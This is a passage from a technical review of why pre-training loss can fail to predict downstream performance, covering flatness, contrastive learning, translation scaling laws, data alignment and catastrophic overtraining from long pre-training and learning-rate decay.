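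The counting solution is flatter because only one of its two neurons is active at a time. In the memorizing solution, many neurons are active at once and partly cancel one another. If a single neuron produces the correct output of 1, a 10% error in its output weight changes the result by 0.1. If one neuron contributes 5 and another −4, the same error in the first neuron's output weight changes the result by 0.5.

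The theorem concerns the solution with the smallest trace among those with zero pre-training loss. If a developer keeps that solution's features and fits a new output layer to $n$ labelled downstream strings, the downstream error is zero with probability at least $1-2^{-n}$. With ten strings, this probability is over 99.9%.

The theorem doesn't show that training will find this solution, and neither does the earlier argument about drift. The drift depends on gradient noise that persists at the minimum loss, as it does when tokens are unpredictable. In the bracket language, the other tokens fully determine the missing one, and the theorem uses squared error, so at zero loss every example's gradient is zero and the noise disappears. The paper proves that SGD can favour flat solutions and that the flattest solution can transfer best, but the two proofs apply to different settings.

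Applying either result to large language models requires a further inference, because real pre-training stops well before the loss reaches its minimum. Liu and colleagues did not try to reach that minimum on real text because it would have taken too much compute.

### Contrastive learning

Models that learn from unlabeled images can have the same problem. In contrastive learning, a network learns to give similar features to two altered copies of the same image, such as different crops, and dissimilar features to different images. In *Understanding Contrastive Learning Requires Incorporating Inductive Biases*, Saunshi, Ash and colleagues (2022) showed that proofs linking low contrastive loss to good classification features can give vacuous guarantees if they ignore the architecture and the training algorithm.

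In the researchers' simplest example, each input is a list of +1s and −1s, and only the first few entries determine its label. They made altered copies by multiplying all the other entries by a random factor between 0 and 1.

| Features | Contrastive loss | Downstream accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible, by construction | 4.939 | 100% |
| Useless, by construction | 4.939 | 50% |
| Small neural network | 5.039 | 74.1% |
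| Same network with weight decay | 5.040 | 89.5% |
| Linear model | 5.134 | 99.5% |

The linear model had the highest loss and almost perfect accuracy. Weight decay raised the neural network's accuracy by 15 points with practically no effect on its loss. The weight decay result is close to what Liu and colleagues found, since the architecture is the same and only the training differs.

The useless features are possible because shrinking an entry doesn't change its sign, so the altered copies still identify the original input. Suppose someone takes a network with good features and randomly gives each input the features of another. Copies of one input still match each other and differ from those of other inputs, so the loss is unchanged. But inputs with the same label are no longer near one another. Saunshi and colleagues proved that this is always possible when copies of different inputs never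 coincide and there are many more inputs than features.

Real images nearly meet this condition. Given an altered copy of a CIFAR-10 photograph, a classifier could identify the original among 5,000 photographs of the same class more than 99.5% of the time. When the researchers added a few pixels that identified each image, Vision Transformers and MLP-Mixers reached a much lower contrastive loss than a ResNet, but classification using their features was little better than guessing. The ResNet did not use the extra pixels, and its features remained good.

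The architecture had evidently kept it from using the shortcut. *A Theoretical Study of Inductive Biases in Contrastive Learning* (HaoChen and Ma, 2022) develops a theory of this effect, in which a network with limited capacity finds only the groupings of the data that suit its architecture. More data may not substitute for a suitable architecture. *The Loss Is Not Enough* (2026) reports experiments in which contrastive training failed to recover the structure of the data when the altered copies varied too little, regardless of the amount of data, unless the architecture was suitably constrained.

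### Flatness in models trained on real text

The argument about drift has some support from ordinary pre-training. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?*, trained models, mostly with 93 or 170 million parameters, on educational web pages. Smaller batches, which give noisier gradients, led to flatter solutions, but larger batches led to a lower loss. In the theory, noise selects the flattest of several equally good solutions, but these results suggest that before the loss reaches its floor, noise can also change the loss.

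The learning rate involves a similar trade-off. Developers usually lower it towards the end of pre-training because this reduces the loss. Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, compared six schedules that lower the rate with one that kept it constant after a short warm-up. The constant rate gave a higher loss than the best of the six, by 0.071 nats for a model with 1 billion parameters and 0.127 for one with 8 billion. After fine-tuning on instructions, the constant-rate models scored 0.3 and 1.1 points higher, respectively, than the best of the others. They were also in flatter regions of the loss landscape. This is only suggestive evidence that flatness helps transfer, because the 0.3-point lead is small enough to be chance and the learning rate affects much besides flatness.

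Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, intervened more directly by using sharpness-aware minimization (SAM). At each step, SAM moves the weights a short distance in the direction that raises the loss fastest, calculates the gradient there, and applies it to the original weights. This favours solutions where nearby weights also have a low loss.

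The researchers then fine-tuned the models and measured how much their original pre-training loss rose, a sign of forgetting. Among models with 60 million parameters and the same pre-training loss, those trained with SAM forgot less when fine-tuned to the same level on a new task. The reason seems to be curvature in one particular direction. If fine-tuning moves the weights by $\Delta$, the increase in the pre-training loss is roughly

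$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert\Delta\rVert^2\,\kappa$$

where $\kappa$ is the curvature along $\Delta$. SAM reduced $\kappa$, and also slowed its growth during long pre-training. The trace adds up the curvature in all directions, most of which fine-tuning may never take, so it could easily miss such a change.

SAM also helped when Watts and colleagues used it only for the last 50 billion tokens of training a 1-billion-parameter model. Before fine-tuning, the model's average benchmark score was slightly lower than with the usual optimizer (42.9 versus 43.2), but the model lost 31% less of its performance after fine-tuning on mathematics problems. SAM had no such benefit after fine-tuning on music data. This is the best evidence that flatness matters in realistic models, but it mostly concerns keeping old abilities rather than learning new ones.

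The trace has done badly as a way to choose between models. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, measured it in nine pre-trained models from the Qwen and Llama families. It had a rank correlation of −0.90 with the models' scores on four business tasks, but it also had a correlation of −0.95 with model size. After the researchers adjusted for size, only about −0.15 of the correlation with scores remained. Size could also explain part of the link that Liu and colleagues found.

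O'Neill and colleagues then scored 220 fine-tuned versions of two models with 8 billion parameters. Lower fine-tuning loss was associated with higher quality for both models, but the trace predicted quality less well, and in one group the sharper versions did better. The setting differed somewhat from that of Liu and colleagues, because the losses were unequal and the scores were for the task the models had just learned. In pairs whose losses were within 0.01 nats, the flatter model scored higher between 57% and 77% of the time, depending on the group. Flatness was more closely related to how well the models still followed general instructions. Across eight models trained with two optimizers, instruction following had a rank correlation of −0.71 with the trace and −0.36 with loss, though eight models are too few to be conclusive.

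Flatter solutions aren't always better, even on the task a network was trained for. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, found that weight decay, data augmentation and even SAM often led to sharper solutions, which sometimes generalized better. They argue that some functions need sharper solutions than others, for example when the boundary between two classes is tight.

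### Distance from the downstream solution

The clearest case of unequal transfer at equal loss on real text comes from work that doesn't rely on flatness. In *Nexus*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) pre-trained two models with 3 billion parameters on the same data, one with AdamW and the other with AdamW plus their own method. The losses were nearly equal, at 1.606 and 1.602, but the average scores on eight benchmarks were 37.1% and 40.3%. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, accuracy was 44% with AdamW alone and 59% with the added method.

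Their explanation starts from the downstream loss $L_T$. If $\theta$ is the pre-trained solution and $\theta_T$ the nearest one that is best for the downstream task, then

$$L_T(\theta) \approx L_T(\theta_T) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert\theta-\theta_T\rVert^2\,\kappa_T$$

where $\kappa_T$ is the curvature of the downstream loss between them. Flatness reduces the last factor, while Nexus aims to reduce the distance. It does so by favouring weights at which different kinds of training data, such as code and mathematics, call for similar updates. The idea is that a solution close to the best one for each kind of training data will also be close to the best one for a new task.

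The gap in transfer is fairly convincing, because Nexus lowered the average loss on the downstream tests by about 0.03 nats under both learning-rate schedules, several times the difference in pre-training loss. The 15-point gain on GSM8K is not reliable, because it disappeared under the second schedule (60% with AdamW and 59% with Nexus).

The evidence for the explanation is weaker. In the main comparison, performance improved most on GSM8K, but the distance to its best solution fell by less than 3%, and its updates became less similar to those for the training data. The distances for the other tests changed by less than 1%.

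Chen and colleagues also tested Muon, the other optimizer in the study of fine-tuned models. Muon reached a lower pre-training loss than AdamW and better downstream results. The two optimizers followed almost the same curve of downstream loss against pre-training loss, so a developer could have relied on pre-training loss to choose between them.

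## Translation models whose loss falls while translation quality does not rise

A lower loss on a downstream task does not always mean better results on that task. Isik, Ponomareva and colleagues (2024) found this for translation in *Scaling Laws for Downstream Task Performance of Large Language Models*. They pre-trained a 3-billion-parameter T5 model on web text in English, German, French or Romanian, or on mixtures of English and one other language. They then fine-tuned checkpoints from each run to translate from English into German, French or Romanian. The model never saw the same pre-training text twice, so each later checkpoint had learned from more data.

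The translation datasets had 3 billion tokens for German, 21 billion for French and 312 million for Romanian. The researchers also fine-tuned on about 1% and 0.2% of each.

After fine-tuning, the researchers measured the loss on held-out translations and the quality of the model's translations. Both are downstream measures, so a disagreement between them is not a gap between upstream and downstream performance. Upstream, the researchers tracked the amount of pre-training data, not the pre-training loss. More data normally lowers that loss too, so a later checkpoint that translates worse than an earlier one is probably also a reversal.

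### BLEU, COMET and the loss

BLEU, the most familiar automatic score for translation, compares a model's output with a human reference translation:

$$\text{BLEU} = \text{BP}\cdot(p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4)^{1/4}$$

Here $p_n$ is the share of $n$-word sequences in the output that also occur in the reference. BP, the brevity penalty, is 1 unless the output is shorter than the reference. Researchers usually calculate BLEU over a whole test set and multiply it by 100. For example, suppose the reference is a single sentence, "The committee approved the new budget on Monday", and the model writes "passed" instead of "approved". The matches are 7 of 8 single words, 5 of 7 pairs, 3 of 6 triples and 2 of 5 four-word sequences. BLEU is 59, although the translation is fine.

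COMET depends less on exact wording. *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026) explains that it uses a neural network to encode the source sentence, the output and the reference, and to predict the rating a person would give. Its scores have agreed with human judgements more consistently than BLEU's have. Isik and colleagues used both metrics, along with ROUGE, which also measures word overlap.

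The loss differs from all three because it doesn't involve producing a translation. The model always gets the correct preceding words, whatever it would have written itself. Suppose it gives the correct next word a probability of 1% at one position and 45% at another, where the best wrong word has 40%. After more pre-training, the two probabilities are 5% and 38%, and the wrong word at the second position has 42%. The total loss at these positions has dropped by 1.44 nats. But a model that always writes its most likely word still gets the first one wrong, and now gets the second wrong as well. It then has to continue from its own mistakes. (Multiple-choice accuracy can also fall while the loss improves, because it depends on the probabilities of the wrong options.)

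Earlier evidence had suggested that BLEU follows the loss closely. Gordon, Duh and Kaplan (2021), in *Data and Parameter Scaling Laws for Neural Machine Translation*, trained small models from scratch to translate Russian, German and Chinese into English, and found that

$$\text{BLEU} \approx C\,e^{-kL}$$

where $C$ and $k$ can differ between language pairs. In terms of perplexity $P$, this is $C/P^k$. Gordon and colleagues offered an intuition for it: $1/P$ is roughly the share of words a model would get right if it picked them at random according to its own probabilities. They warned that real systems search for a likely translation instead, and that BLEU also counts longer sequences.

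### A score for language overlap

Isik and colleagues wanted to know how results depend on the match between pre-training text and translation task. They defined an alignment score from the shares of the source and target languages in the pre-training data:

$$S = P_{\text{source}}\,P_{\text{target}} + 0.7\,P_{\text{source}} + 0.8\,P_{\text{target}}$$

For English-to-French translation, it gives these values:

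| Pre-training text | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Half English, half French | 0.25 + 0.35 + 0.40 | 1.00 |
| 30% English, 70% French | 0.21 + 0.21 + 0.56 | 0.98 |
| French only | 0 + 0 + 0.80 | 0.80 |
| English only | 0 + 0.70 + 0 | 0.70 |
| German only or Romanian only | 0 + 0 + 0 | 0.00 |

This score measures only a narrow kind of task mismatch. The researchers chose the weights 0.7 and 0.8 themselves. The score does not account for topic, style, quality or similarity between languages. For example, French text adds nothing to the score for English-to-Romanian translation, although French and Romanian are related.

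The weights don't fit the results very well. Pre-training on French alone worked almost as well for English-to-French as the balanced mixture did, while English alone was much worse, but the score puts French alone closer to English alone than to the mixture. The same happened with German, and Isik and colleagues left explaining this to future work.

### More pre-training with balanced data

When half of the pre-training text was English and half was in the target language, all the measures improved steadily with more pre-training. The researchers fitted one law to the translation scores and another to the downstream loss, both as functions of the number of pre-training tokens $D$:

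$$f(D) = \big(\log(A\,D^{\alpha})\big)^{\beta}, \qquad L(D) = E + \frac{A}{D^{\alpha}}$$

Each law has its own fitted constants. The second has the same form as the usual laws for pre-training loss. In the first, the expression inside the outer brackets equals $\log A + \alpha\log D$, so if $\beta$ were 1, every doubling of the data would add the same number of points.

The paper plots the scores instead of listing them, but its fitted constants give approximate BLEU values for the balanced mixtures:

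| Target language | Fine-tuning tokens | BLEU after 10 billion pre-training tokens | BLEU after 100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 6 million | 12 | 18 |
| German | 31 million | 15 | 20 |
| German | 3 billion | 30 | 32 |
| French | 42 million | 27 | 34 |
| French | 210 million | 29 | 35 |
| French | 21 billion | 40 | 41 |
| Romanian | 625,000 | 7 | 16 |
| Romanian | 3 million | 12 | 20 |
| Romanian | 312 million | 23 | 29 |

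(Because the constants are rounded, the scores for the full German and French datasets could be off by up to about 5 points, but this hardly affects the change along a row.)

Increasing pre-training tenfold more than doubles BLEU with the smallest Romanian dataset but adds only about a point with the full French dataset. Isik and colleagues found that, with plenty of fine-tuning data, pre-trained models did little or no better than models trained from scratch on the translation data, and concluded that pre-training is unnecessary in such cases. "Plenty" seems to mean billions of tokens, since the fitted law still gives a gain of about 6 points with all 312 million Romanian tokens.

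This resembles the ImageNet results for cars and aircraft, where pre-trained weights barely improved final accuracy. A developer who tests only with a large fine-tuning dataset could conclude that upstream improvements don't transfer, when the downstream data have made them redundant.

### Where BLEU stopped following the loss

In English-to-French translation, after pre-training on English alone and fine-tuning on 42 or 210 million tokens, BLEU at first rose as the law predicted. Beyond a certain amount of pre-training, BLEU stopped following the law and sometimes fell, while the downstream loss kept falling smoothly. BLEU also deviated from the law after pre-training on German alone or Romanian alone, but not on French alone.

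COMET and ROUGE scores also fluctuated, so BLEU's penalty for good synonyms does not fully explain why translation quality failed to rise as loss fell. A single failed run is also an unlikely cause, because a 770-million-parameter model pre-trained on English showed the same pattern.

Isik and colleagues looked at the parts of BLEU separately to find out why the scores dropped. The brevity penalty was 1 in all their experiments, which means the translations weren't too short. The drops therefore came from the precision terms, as fewer of the translations' word sequences matched the reference. This doesn't explain why the model's wording got worse as its probabilities improved.

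Low language overlap can't fully explain why the law failed. English-only pre-training has an overlap score of 0.7 for both German and French, yet the German results followed the law. English-to-German translation also followed it after pre-training on only French or only Romanian, where the score is zero. The law failed only where the score was low, but it often held at low scores too. The researchers suggested that a more linguistic definition of alignment might help.

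For German, BLEU and loss stayed closely linked across all the pre-training datasets, as Gordon and colleagues had proposed. The relation did not hold for French, where BLEU and loss sometimes rose together. Gordon and colleagues had not pre-trained their models on other data, which may be why they did not see this.

The loss was still useful for comparing pre-training mixtures, since it correctly ranked English-only pre-training below the balanced mixtures for both German and French. But a developer watching only the loss would have kept adding English text after the model had stopped getting better at French.

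### Translation models without pre-training

*Scaling Laws for Neural Machine Translation* (2021) reports a similar split between loss and quality in models of different sizes trained directly on translation, so the split doesn't require a mismatch between pre-training and translation. It depended on which side of the test data was the original. In a target-original test set, people wrote the sentences in the target language and translators produced the source side. In a source-original set, the reference is itself a translation.

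Larger models had lower loss on both target-original and source-original sets. BLEU rose with model size on the target-original sets, but on the source-original sets it began to fall beyond a certain size. BLEURT, a learned score like COMET, showed the same pattern. The gap between large and small models lasted throughout training, so training for too long was not the cause.

One possible reason is that translated text, which serves as the reference in source-original test sets, is simpler and more uniform than original writing. Making the baseline model 2.5 times larger brought it within 0.05 nats of the lowest achievable loss on every source-original set, while the target-original sets required a model about 11 times larger. When the loss is that close to its minimum, small gains in probability may matter less than how the system chooses its output. The search procedure was tuned for the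 baseline model and the same settings were used for all the others, which could have put the larger models at a disadvantage.

The study also found that, at similar test loss, models enlarged mainly in the encoder translated better than those enlarged mainly in the decoder. Again, the researchers couldn't tell whether the search settings or the architectures caused the difference.

The origin of the test sentences is unlikely to explain the French results on its own, because models with French in their pre-training data kept improving on the same translation task. The problem must have depended at least partly on the pre-training text.

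### A procedure for judging pre-training data

Isik and colleagues turned their findings into a procedure for deciding whether a pre-training dataset is worth using:

1. Pre-train for as long as the budget allows, fine-tuning a checkpoint from time to time and recording its translation score.
2. With three or more scores, try to fit the law.
3. If the scores go up and down, expect no benefit from more of the same data. Compare the best checkpoint with a model trained only on the translation data to see what pre-training has added.
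4. If the law fits, use it to predict the score with more pre-training. Continue only if the predicted score is good enough, and stop if later scores leave the curve.

Testing the downstream score directly is sensible but slow. On the researchers' hardware, pre-training the larger model for a million steps took 15 to 20 hours and each fine-tuning run took 5 to 7, so testing three checkpoints takes about as long as the whole pre-training run.

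Three scores are also too few to test the law, because it has three constants and can fit almost any three steadily rising points. A fourth score would partly test the curve, but in the French experiments the law fitted the earlier checkpoints and failed only at later ones.

The size of the fitting error does not reliably separate good pre-training datasets from bad ones. With 42 million tokens of French fine-tuning data, the published error was 0.042 for English-only pre-training, where the law failed, and 0.061 for the balanced mixture, where it held. The fitted constants are also unstable. For English-only pre-training and French fine-tuning, $\beta$ was about 11,100 with the smallest fine-tuning dataset, 0.20 with the middle one and 0.01 with the largest. Very different constants can evidently produce similar curves over the range of the data, which is a reason not to extrapolate far.

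### Data alignment in other tasks

The researchers also tested their law outside translation by fine-tuning checkpoints of the English-only model on seven SuperGLUE tasks. They reported that the law described the scores for question answering, reasoning, reading comprehension and textual entailment (deciding whether one statement follows from another). This supports the law only where the languages match, because both the pre-training text and the tests are in English. The experiment included no poorly matched dataset, so it can't show whether misalignment would make SuperGLUE scores fall while the loss improves. The version of the paper published at the ICLR conference in 2025 has a narrower title, *Scaling Laws for Downstream Task Performance in Machine Translation*, which fits the evidence better.

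In *Quantifying the Importance of Data Alignment in Downstream Model Performance*, Chawla, Sahai and colleagues (2025) measured alignment more broadly, by comparing datasets through features calculated by a neural network. They pre-trained small GPT-2 models on medical abstracts, patent texts or both, and their measure explained about 80% of the variance in loss across combinations of training and test data. Some of that relationship may arise because certain test texts are harder for any model to predict. The study also measured only loss, so it doesn't show whether closer alignment improves task scores.

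Ghunaim, Hammoud and Ghanem (2025), in *On the Importance of Pretraining Data Alignment for Atomic Property Prediction*, did test task performance. They compared the averages and spreads of features from pre-training and downstream molecules, then pre-trained on the dataset most similar to the downstream data. With 10 million training examples, their models performed as well as or better than one that had processed 240 million from a mixture of datasets. Adding less similar data sometimes made predictions worse, as extra English text did in the French experiments.

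The most detailed evidence for language models comes from *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), which selected web pages by their similarity to benchmark training questions. Its researchers trained models with 7 billion parameters on pages chosen to match a single benchmark or all ten:

| Benchmark matched | HellaSwag | MMLU | TriviaQA | Average of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
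| HellaSwag (continuing a text) | 61.5 | 28.7 | 15.6 | 54.1 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 50.8 | 53.0 | 25.3 | 56.9 |
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 50.4 | 42.2 | 48.8 | 58.7 |
| All ten | 59.9 | 48.9 | 40.4 | 62.3 |

The model size and the amount of training were the same in every row, so the differences come from the choice of text. The model trained on pages similar to HellaSwag scored barely above chance (25%) on MMLU. Pre-training loss would not help choose between these datasets, because text that is easier to predict gives a lower loss whether or not the model learns anything useful from it.

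Matching the training data to some benchmarks can also lower scores on others. After ten times as much training, the model trained on data matched to all ten benchmarks averaged 66.5 on them, against 64.8 for a standard quality filter. On 39 other benchmarks it averaged 44.2, against 46.3 for the filter. Training on pages chosen to match those 39 gave 46.4 on them and 65.0 on the original ten, slightly better than the filter on both.

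## Longer pre-training that makes models harder to fine-tune

In the French translation experiments, more pre-training on English text sometimes made the fine-tuned model worse. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar reversal that a mismatch of languages can't explain. The paper calls it *catastrophic overtraining*, meaning that pre-training beyond some number of tokens lowers a model's performance after fine-tuning or some other change to its weights.

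This matters most for small models. Because they are cheap to run, developers now train them far beyond the compute-optimal ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter. Meta, for example, pre-trained Llama-3-8B on 15 trillion tokens, or almost 1,900 per parameter.

### OLMo-1B after 2.3 and 3 trillion tokens

OLMo-1B is an open model with about 1 billion parameters, and its developers published checkpoints from throughout its pre-training. Springer and colleagues took six of these, taken after 0.04 to 3.1 trillion tokens, and fine-tuned each on 180,000 instructions and responses from the Anthropic-HH dataset. They tried seven learning rates per checkpoint and kept the one with the best score on AlpacaEval, which measures how often a larger language model judges a model's answers to be better than those of a fixed reference model.

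Before fine-tuning, the checkpoints improved steadily on every benchmark as pre-training continued. After fine-tuning, the checkpoint trained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower on AlpacaEval than the one trained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2% lower on ARC, a set of school science questions. Its performance matched that of the checkpoint trained on half as many tokens, 1.5 trillion. Scores also declined with longer pre-training when the checkpoints were fine-tuned on TULU, another instruction dataset.

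These six checkpoints all come from one pre-training run, and only the last is beyond 2.5 trillion tokens, where the researchers place the turning point. They averaged results over three fine-tuning runs, which reduces the noise from fine-tuning but can't show whether a second pre-training run would have the same turning point.

The researchers fine-tuned the same checkpoints to answer questions about pictures, using a procedure called LLaVA. Scores on picture questions kept rising with more pre-training, so the last checkpoint was the best choice for a developer interested only in pictures. But later checkpoints lost more on text benchmarks during fine-tuning. On PIQA, which tests common sense about everyday objects, they lost more than they had gained from the extra pre-training.

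OLMo models with 7 billion parameters showed no such decline up to 3 trillion tokens, but larger models may still decline with longer training. These models were trained on only about 430 tokens per parameter, while OLMo-1B's decline began at roughly 2,500. If this ratio determines the turning point, a 7-billion-parameter model would reach it at over 17 trillion tokens.

### Controlled runs with the same final learning rate

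A later checkpoint from a single pre-training run has seen more tokens than an earlier one. It has also trained at a lower learning rate, because the rate usually falls during pre-training. Either difference could make it harder to fine-tune.

To remove this confound, Springer and colleagues pre-trained their own models, with 15, 30 or 90 million parameters, on 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 or 128 billion tokens of web text. Each run had its own schedule that lowered the learning rate to zero by the end. The longest run gave the 30-million-parameter model about 4,300 tokens per parameter, well beyond OLMo-1B's ratio.

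Benchmark accuracy is uninformative for models this small, so the researchers measured perplexity. They used perplexity on held-out web text to measure how much a model had retained from pre-training, and perplexity on the fine-tuning task to measure how well it had learned that task.

### The same disturbance does more damage

The researchers first tested a simpler change than fine-tuning, adding random noise to the weights of each pre-trained model. They scaled the noise in each layer to the size of that layer's weights at initialization, so every model got the same amount. Perplexity rose more in models that had been pre-trained longer, an effect they called *progressive sensitivity*.

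Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate had the same effect. The distance the weights moved was roughly proportional to the learning rate and hardly depended on the length of pre-training, so a fixed rate reasonably approximates a perturbation of fixed size.

Whether longer pre-training helps depends on which changes faster, the loss before the disturbance or the damage from it. Here is an invented example with a small disturbance and one that does three times as much damage:

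| Pre-training tokens | Loss before | Small disturbance: damage | Loss after | Large disturbance: damage | Loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 3.60 | 0.02 | 3.62 | 0.06 | 3.66 |
| 8 billion | 3.40 | 0.03 | 3.43 | 0.09 | 3.49 |
| 16 billion | 3.26 | 0.05 | 3.31 | 0.15 | 3.41 |
| 32 billion | 3.16 | 0.08 | 3.24 | 0.24 | 3.40 |
| 64 billion | 3.09 | 0.12 | 3.21 | 0.36 | 3.45 |
| 128 billion | 3.04 | 0.18 | 3.22 | 0.54 | 3.58 |

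From row to row, the loss before the disturbance falls by less and less, while the damage from the disturbance grows. The final loss is lowest at 64 billion tokens with the small disturbance and at 32 billion with the large one, which also makes the loss rise much more steeply afterwards. Springer and colleagues saw the same U-shaped curves in their experiments. Larger disturbances also moved the turning point earlier there, so a developer who fine-tunes gently might never reach it.

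The growing damage is related to flatness, since the curvature of the loss predicts the damage well for very small disturbances. But for disturbances as large as those caused by real fine-tuning, the loss rose substantially more than the curvature predicted. Measuring flatness at the pre-trained weights would therefore underestimate the damage.

### Results with a tuned learning rate

Nobody has to use the same learning rate for every checkpoint. If a longer-trained model is more fragile, a developer can fine-tune it at a lower rate, as long as it still learns the new task. Springer and colleagues described three possible outcomes:

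- If the best rate for the new task stays the same as pre-training gets longer, both the new task and the old abilities eventually suffer.
- If the best rate falls slowly, the new task can keep improving while the old abilities decline.
- If it falls quickly, both keep improving.

They then chose the best rate for the new task at each length of pre-training. These are the results for the 30-million-parameter model on six fine-tuning datasets:

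| Fine-tuning data | New task eventually got worse | Web text eventually got worse |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | No | Yes |
| Python code | No | Yes |
| Film-review sentiment | No | Yes |
| Textual entailment (RTE) | Yes | Yes |
| Question types (TREC) | Yes | No |
| Social common sense (SIQA) | No | No |

Tuning thus protected the new task in four of the six cases but the old abilities in only two. On TREC, only the new task got worse, which doesn't fit any of the three outcomes, so the best learning rate can't be the only factor.

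Fine-tuning with a learning rate below the best one for the new task can delay the decline in old abilities, but the model then learns the new task less well.

### A linear model of the decline

Springer and colleagues also analysed a network simple enough to solve mathematically. It multiplies its input by two $d \times d$ matrices and has to reproduce the output of a fixed target matrix. A standard decomposition splits the target into independent patterns with strengths $\sigma_1 > \sigma_2 > \dots$, and these strengths are the features the network has to learn.

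If the weights start close to zero, the network learns the features one at a time, strongest first. Its loss is the sum of the squared strengths of the features it has not yet learned, so learning the $n$th feature, with strength $\sigma_n$, lowers the loss by $\sigma_n^2$.

Now suppose someone adds random noise with variance $\gamma^2$ to every weight. Each feature the network has learned gives the noise something more to disrupt, and learning feature $n$ changes the expected loss after the noise by

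$$2d\gamma^2\sigma_n - \sigma_n^2$$

Learning a feature lowers the final loss if its strength $\sigma_n$ is greater than $2d\gamma^2$ and raises it if $\sigma_n$ is smaller. With invented strengths of 4, 2, 1 and 0.5 and $2d\gamma^2 = 1.5$, learning the four features changes the final loss by −10, −1, +0.5 and +0.5, so the loss is lowest if pre-training stops after the first two.

Fine-tuning is similar. Suppose the new task has the same patterns with different strengths $\tau_1, \tau_2, \dots$ A feature that the network learned in pre-training moves from $\sigma_n$ to $\tau_n$, while one it hadn't learned stays at zero. Learning feature $n$ during pre-training therefore changes the pre-training loss, measured after fine-tuning, by

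$$(\tau_n-\sigma_n)^2 - \sigma_n^2$$

If $\sigma_n = 1$ and $\tau_n = 3$, a network that never learned the feature has an error of 1 from it, while one that learned it and then moved it to 3 has an error of 4. Learning a feature therefore increases the error whenever $\tau_n$ is more than twice $\sigma_n$. The formal proof uses a factor of four instead of two to leave room for approximation errors. Decline is inevitable if, from some feature onwards, the new task needs every feature at a much greater strength than pre-training did. If the two tasks need the features at similar strengths, the damage still grows with longer pre-training, but not fast enough to cancel the gains.

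A penalty for moving away from the pre-trained weights can help. With a penalty of strength $\lambda$, learning a feature does harm only when $\tau_n > (2+\lambda)\sigma_n$. But the penalty also keeps the network from fully learning the new task, so the trade-off is the same as with a low learning rate.

In this model, if there is no penalty, the network's loss on the new task is the sum of $\tau_i^2$ over the features it did not learn in pre-training, and this sum cannot rise as pre-training continues. The model can therefore account for the lower PIQA scores after training on pictures, but not for the lower AlpacaEval scores, which measured the skill the fine-tuning was meant to teach.

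### Other fine-tuning methods and models

*Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) used the same OLMo-1B checkpoints and two kinds of instruction data to compare ordinary fine-tuning with two gentler methods. One changes gradually from the pre-training loss to the fine-tuning loss, and the other, called replay, mixes a fixed share of pre-training examples into the fine-tuning data. With both methods, models still performed strongly on the new task and declined less with longer pre-training. The decline therefore depends on the fine-tuning method as well as the pre-trained model.

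*The Butterfly Effect* (2025) reports a related fragility in other models. It measures the loss barrier between two fine-tuned models, one of which had its weights changed slightly during fine-tuning. A high barrier means the two runs ended in different regions of the loss landscape. Longer pre-training made small vision models more stable by this measure. It did not consistently do so for MultiBERT, a set of encoder language models, and it sometimes made decoder-only language models less stable. This supports progressive sensitivity only loosely, because two runs can end in different regions and still perform equally well. MultiBERT also went through its training data about 100 times, unlike most large language models.

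### Learning-rate decay as the cause

*(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (Rofin, Varre and Flammarion, 2026) attributes the problem to learning rate decay during pre-training rather than to the number of tokens alone.

Their argument is easiest to follow with a single weight. Let the slope of the loss be $g$, its curvature $h$ and the learning rate $\eta$. One step moves the weight by $\eta g$ and lowers the loss by

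$$\eta g^2\left(1-\tfrac{1}{2}\eta h\right)$$

If $\eta h = 0.2$, the loss falls by 90% of what the slope alone would give, but if $\eta h = 1.6$, it falls by only 20%. In the second case, the weight has to move 4.5 times as far for the same improvement, and in a real network this extra movement can overwrite features from pre-training. The learning rate and the curvature appear in the brackets only as a product, so fine-tuning a sharper model has the same effect there as using a higher learning rate.

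The formula also shows why lowering the learning rate during pre-training could make a model sharper. When $\eta h$ is greater than 2, a step raises the loss, so training is unstable wherever the curvature is above $2/\eta$. In many networks, curvature rises during training to about this limit. Cutting the learning rate to a tenth raises the limit tenfold. Nobody has proved that large language models follow this rule.

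Rofin and colleagues tested the first half of the argument by fine-tuning four models with about 1 billion parameters each. Among versions with the same fine-tuning loss, those with higher fine-tuning rates had changed their internal features more and did worse on six general benchmarks. This means that some forgetting is avoidable, and not all of it comes from fitting new data into a limited number of parameters.

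For the second half, the researchers used published checkpoints of SmolLM3-3B and Apertus 8B, whose developers had kept the learning rate constant for most of pre-training and lowered it at the end. They added noise to the weights and measured how much the predictions changed, nearly the same test Springer and colleagues used. This sensitivity stayed flat while the rate was constant, even though the models were still learning from new tokens. It rose sharply once the rate started to fall, and in SmolLM3-3B, forgetting during fine-tuning increased at the same point.

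This is strong evidence that more tokens don't always make a model more fragile. But in all of Springer and colleagues' controlled runs, the learning rate ended at zero, and the longer runs still produced more fragile models, so a lower final rate can't be the only cause. Longer runs also spend more steps at low rates, which may reconcile the results. The last tenth of a 128-billion-token schedule covers 12.8 billion tokens, over three times as many as the entire shortest run. If curvature takes time to rise to its new limit, the longer runs would end up sharper. Runs that hold the learning rate constant for different lengths of time and then decay it identically could separate the effects of tokens and decay, but none of these studies included them.

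### Mid-training with and without decay

Rofin and colleagues acknowledged that their evidence on decay was correlational. Yano and colleagues changed the schedule directly. Besides their comparison of schedules in ordinary pre-training, they tested *mid-training*, an extra stage on selected high-quality data before fine-tuning. They pre-trained models at a constant learning rate and then either kept the rate constant in mid-training or lowered it to zero. Each row shows the effect of keeping it constant:

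| Model | Loss after mid-training | Average score before fine-tuning | Average score after fine-tuning |
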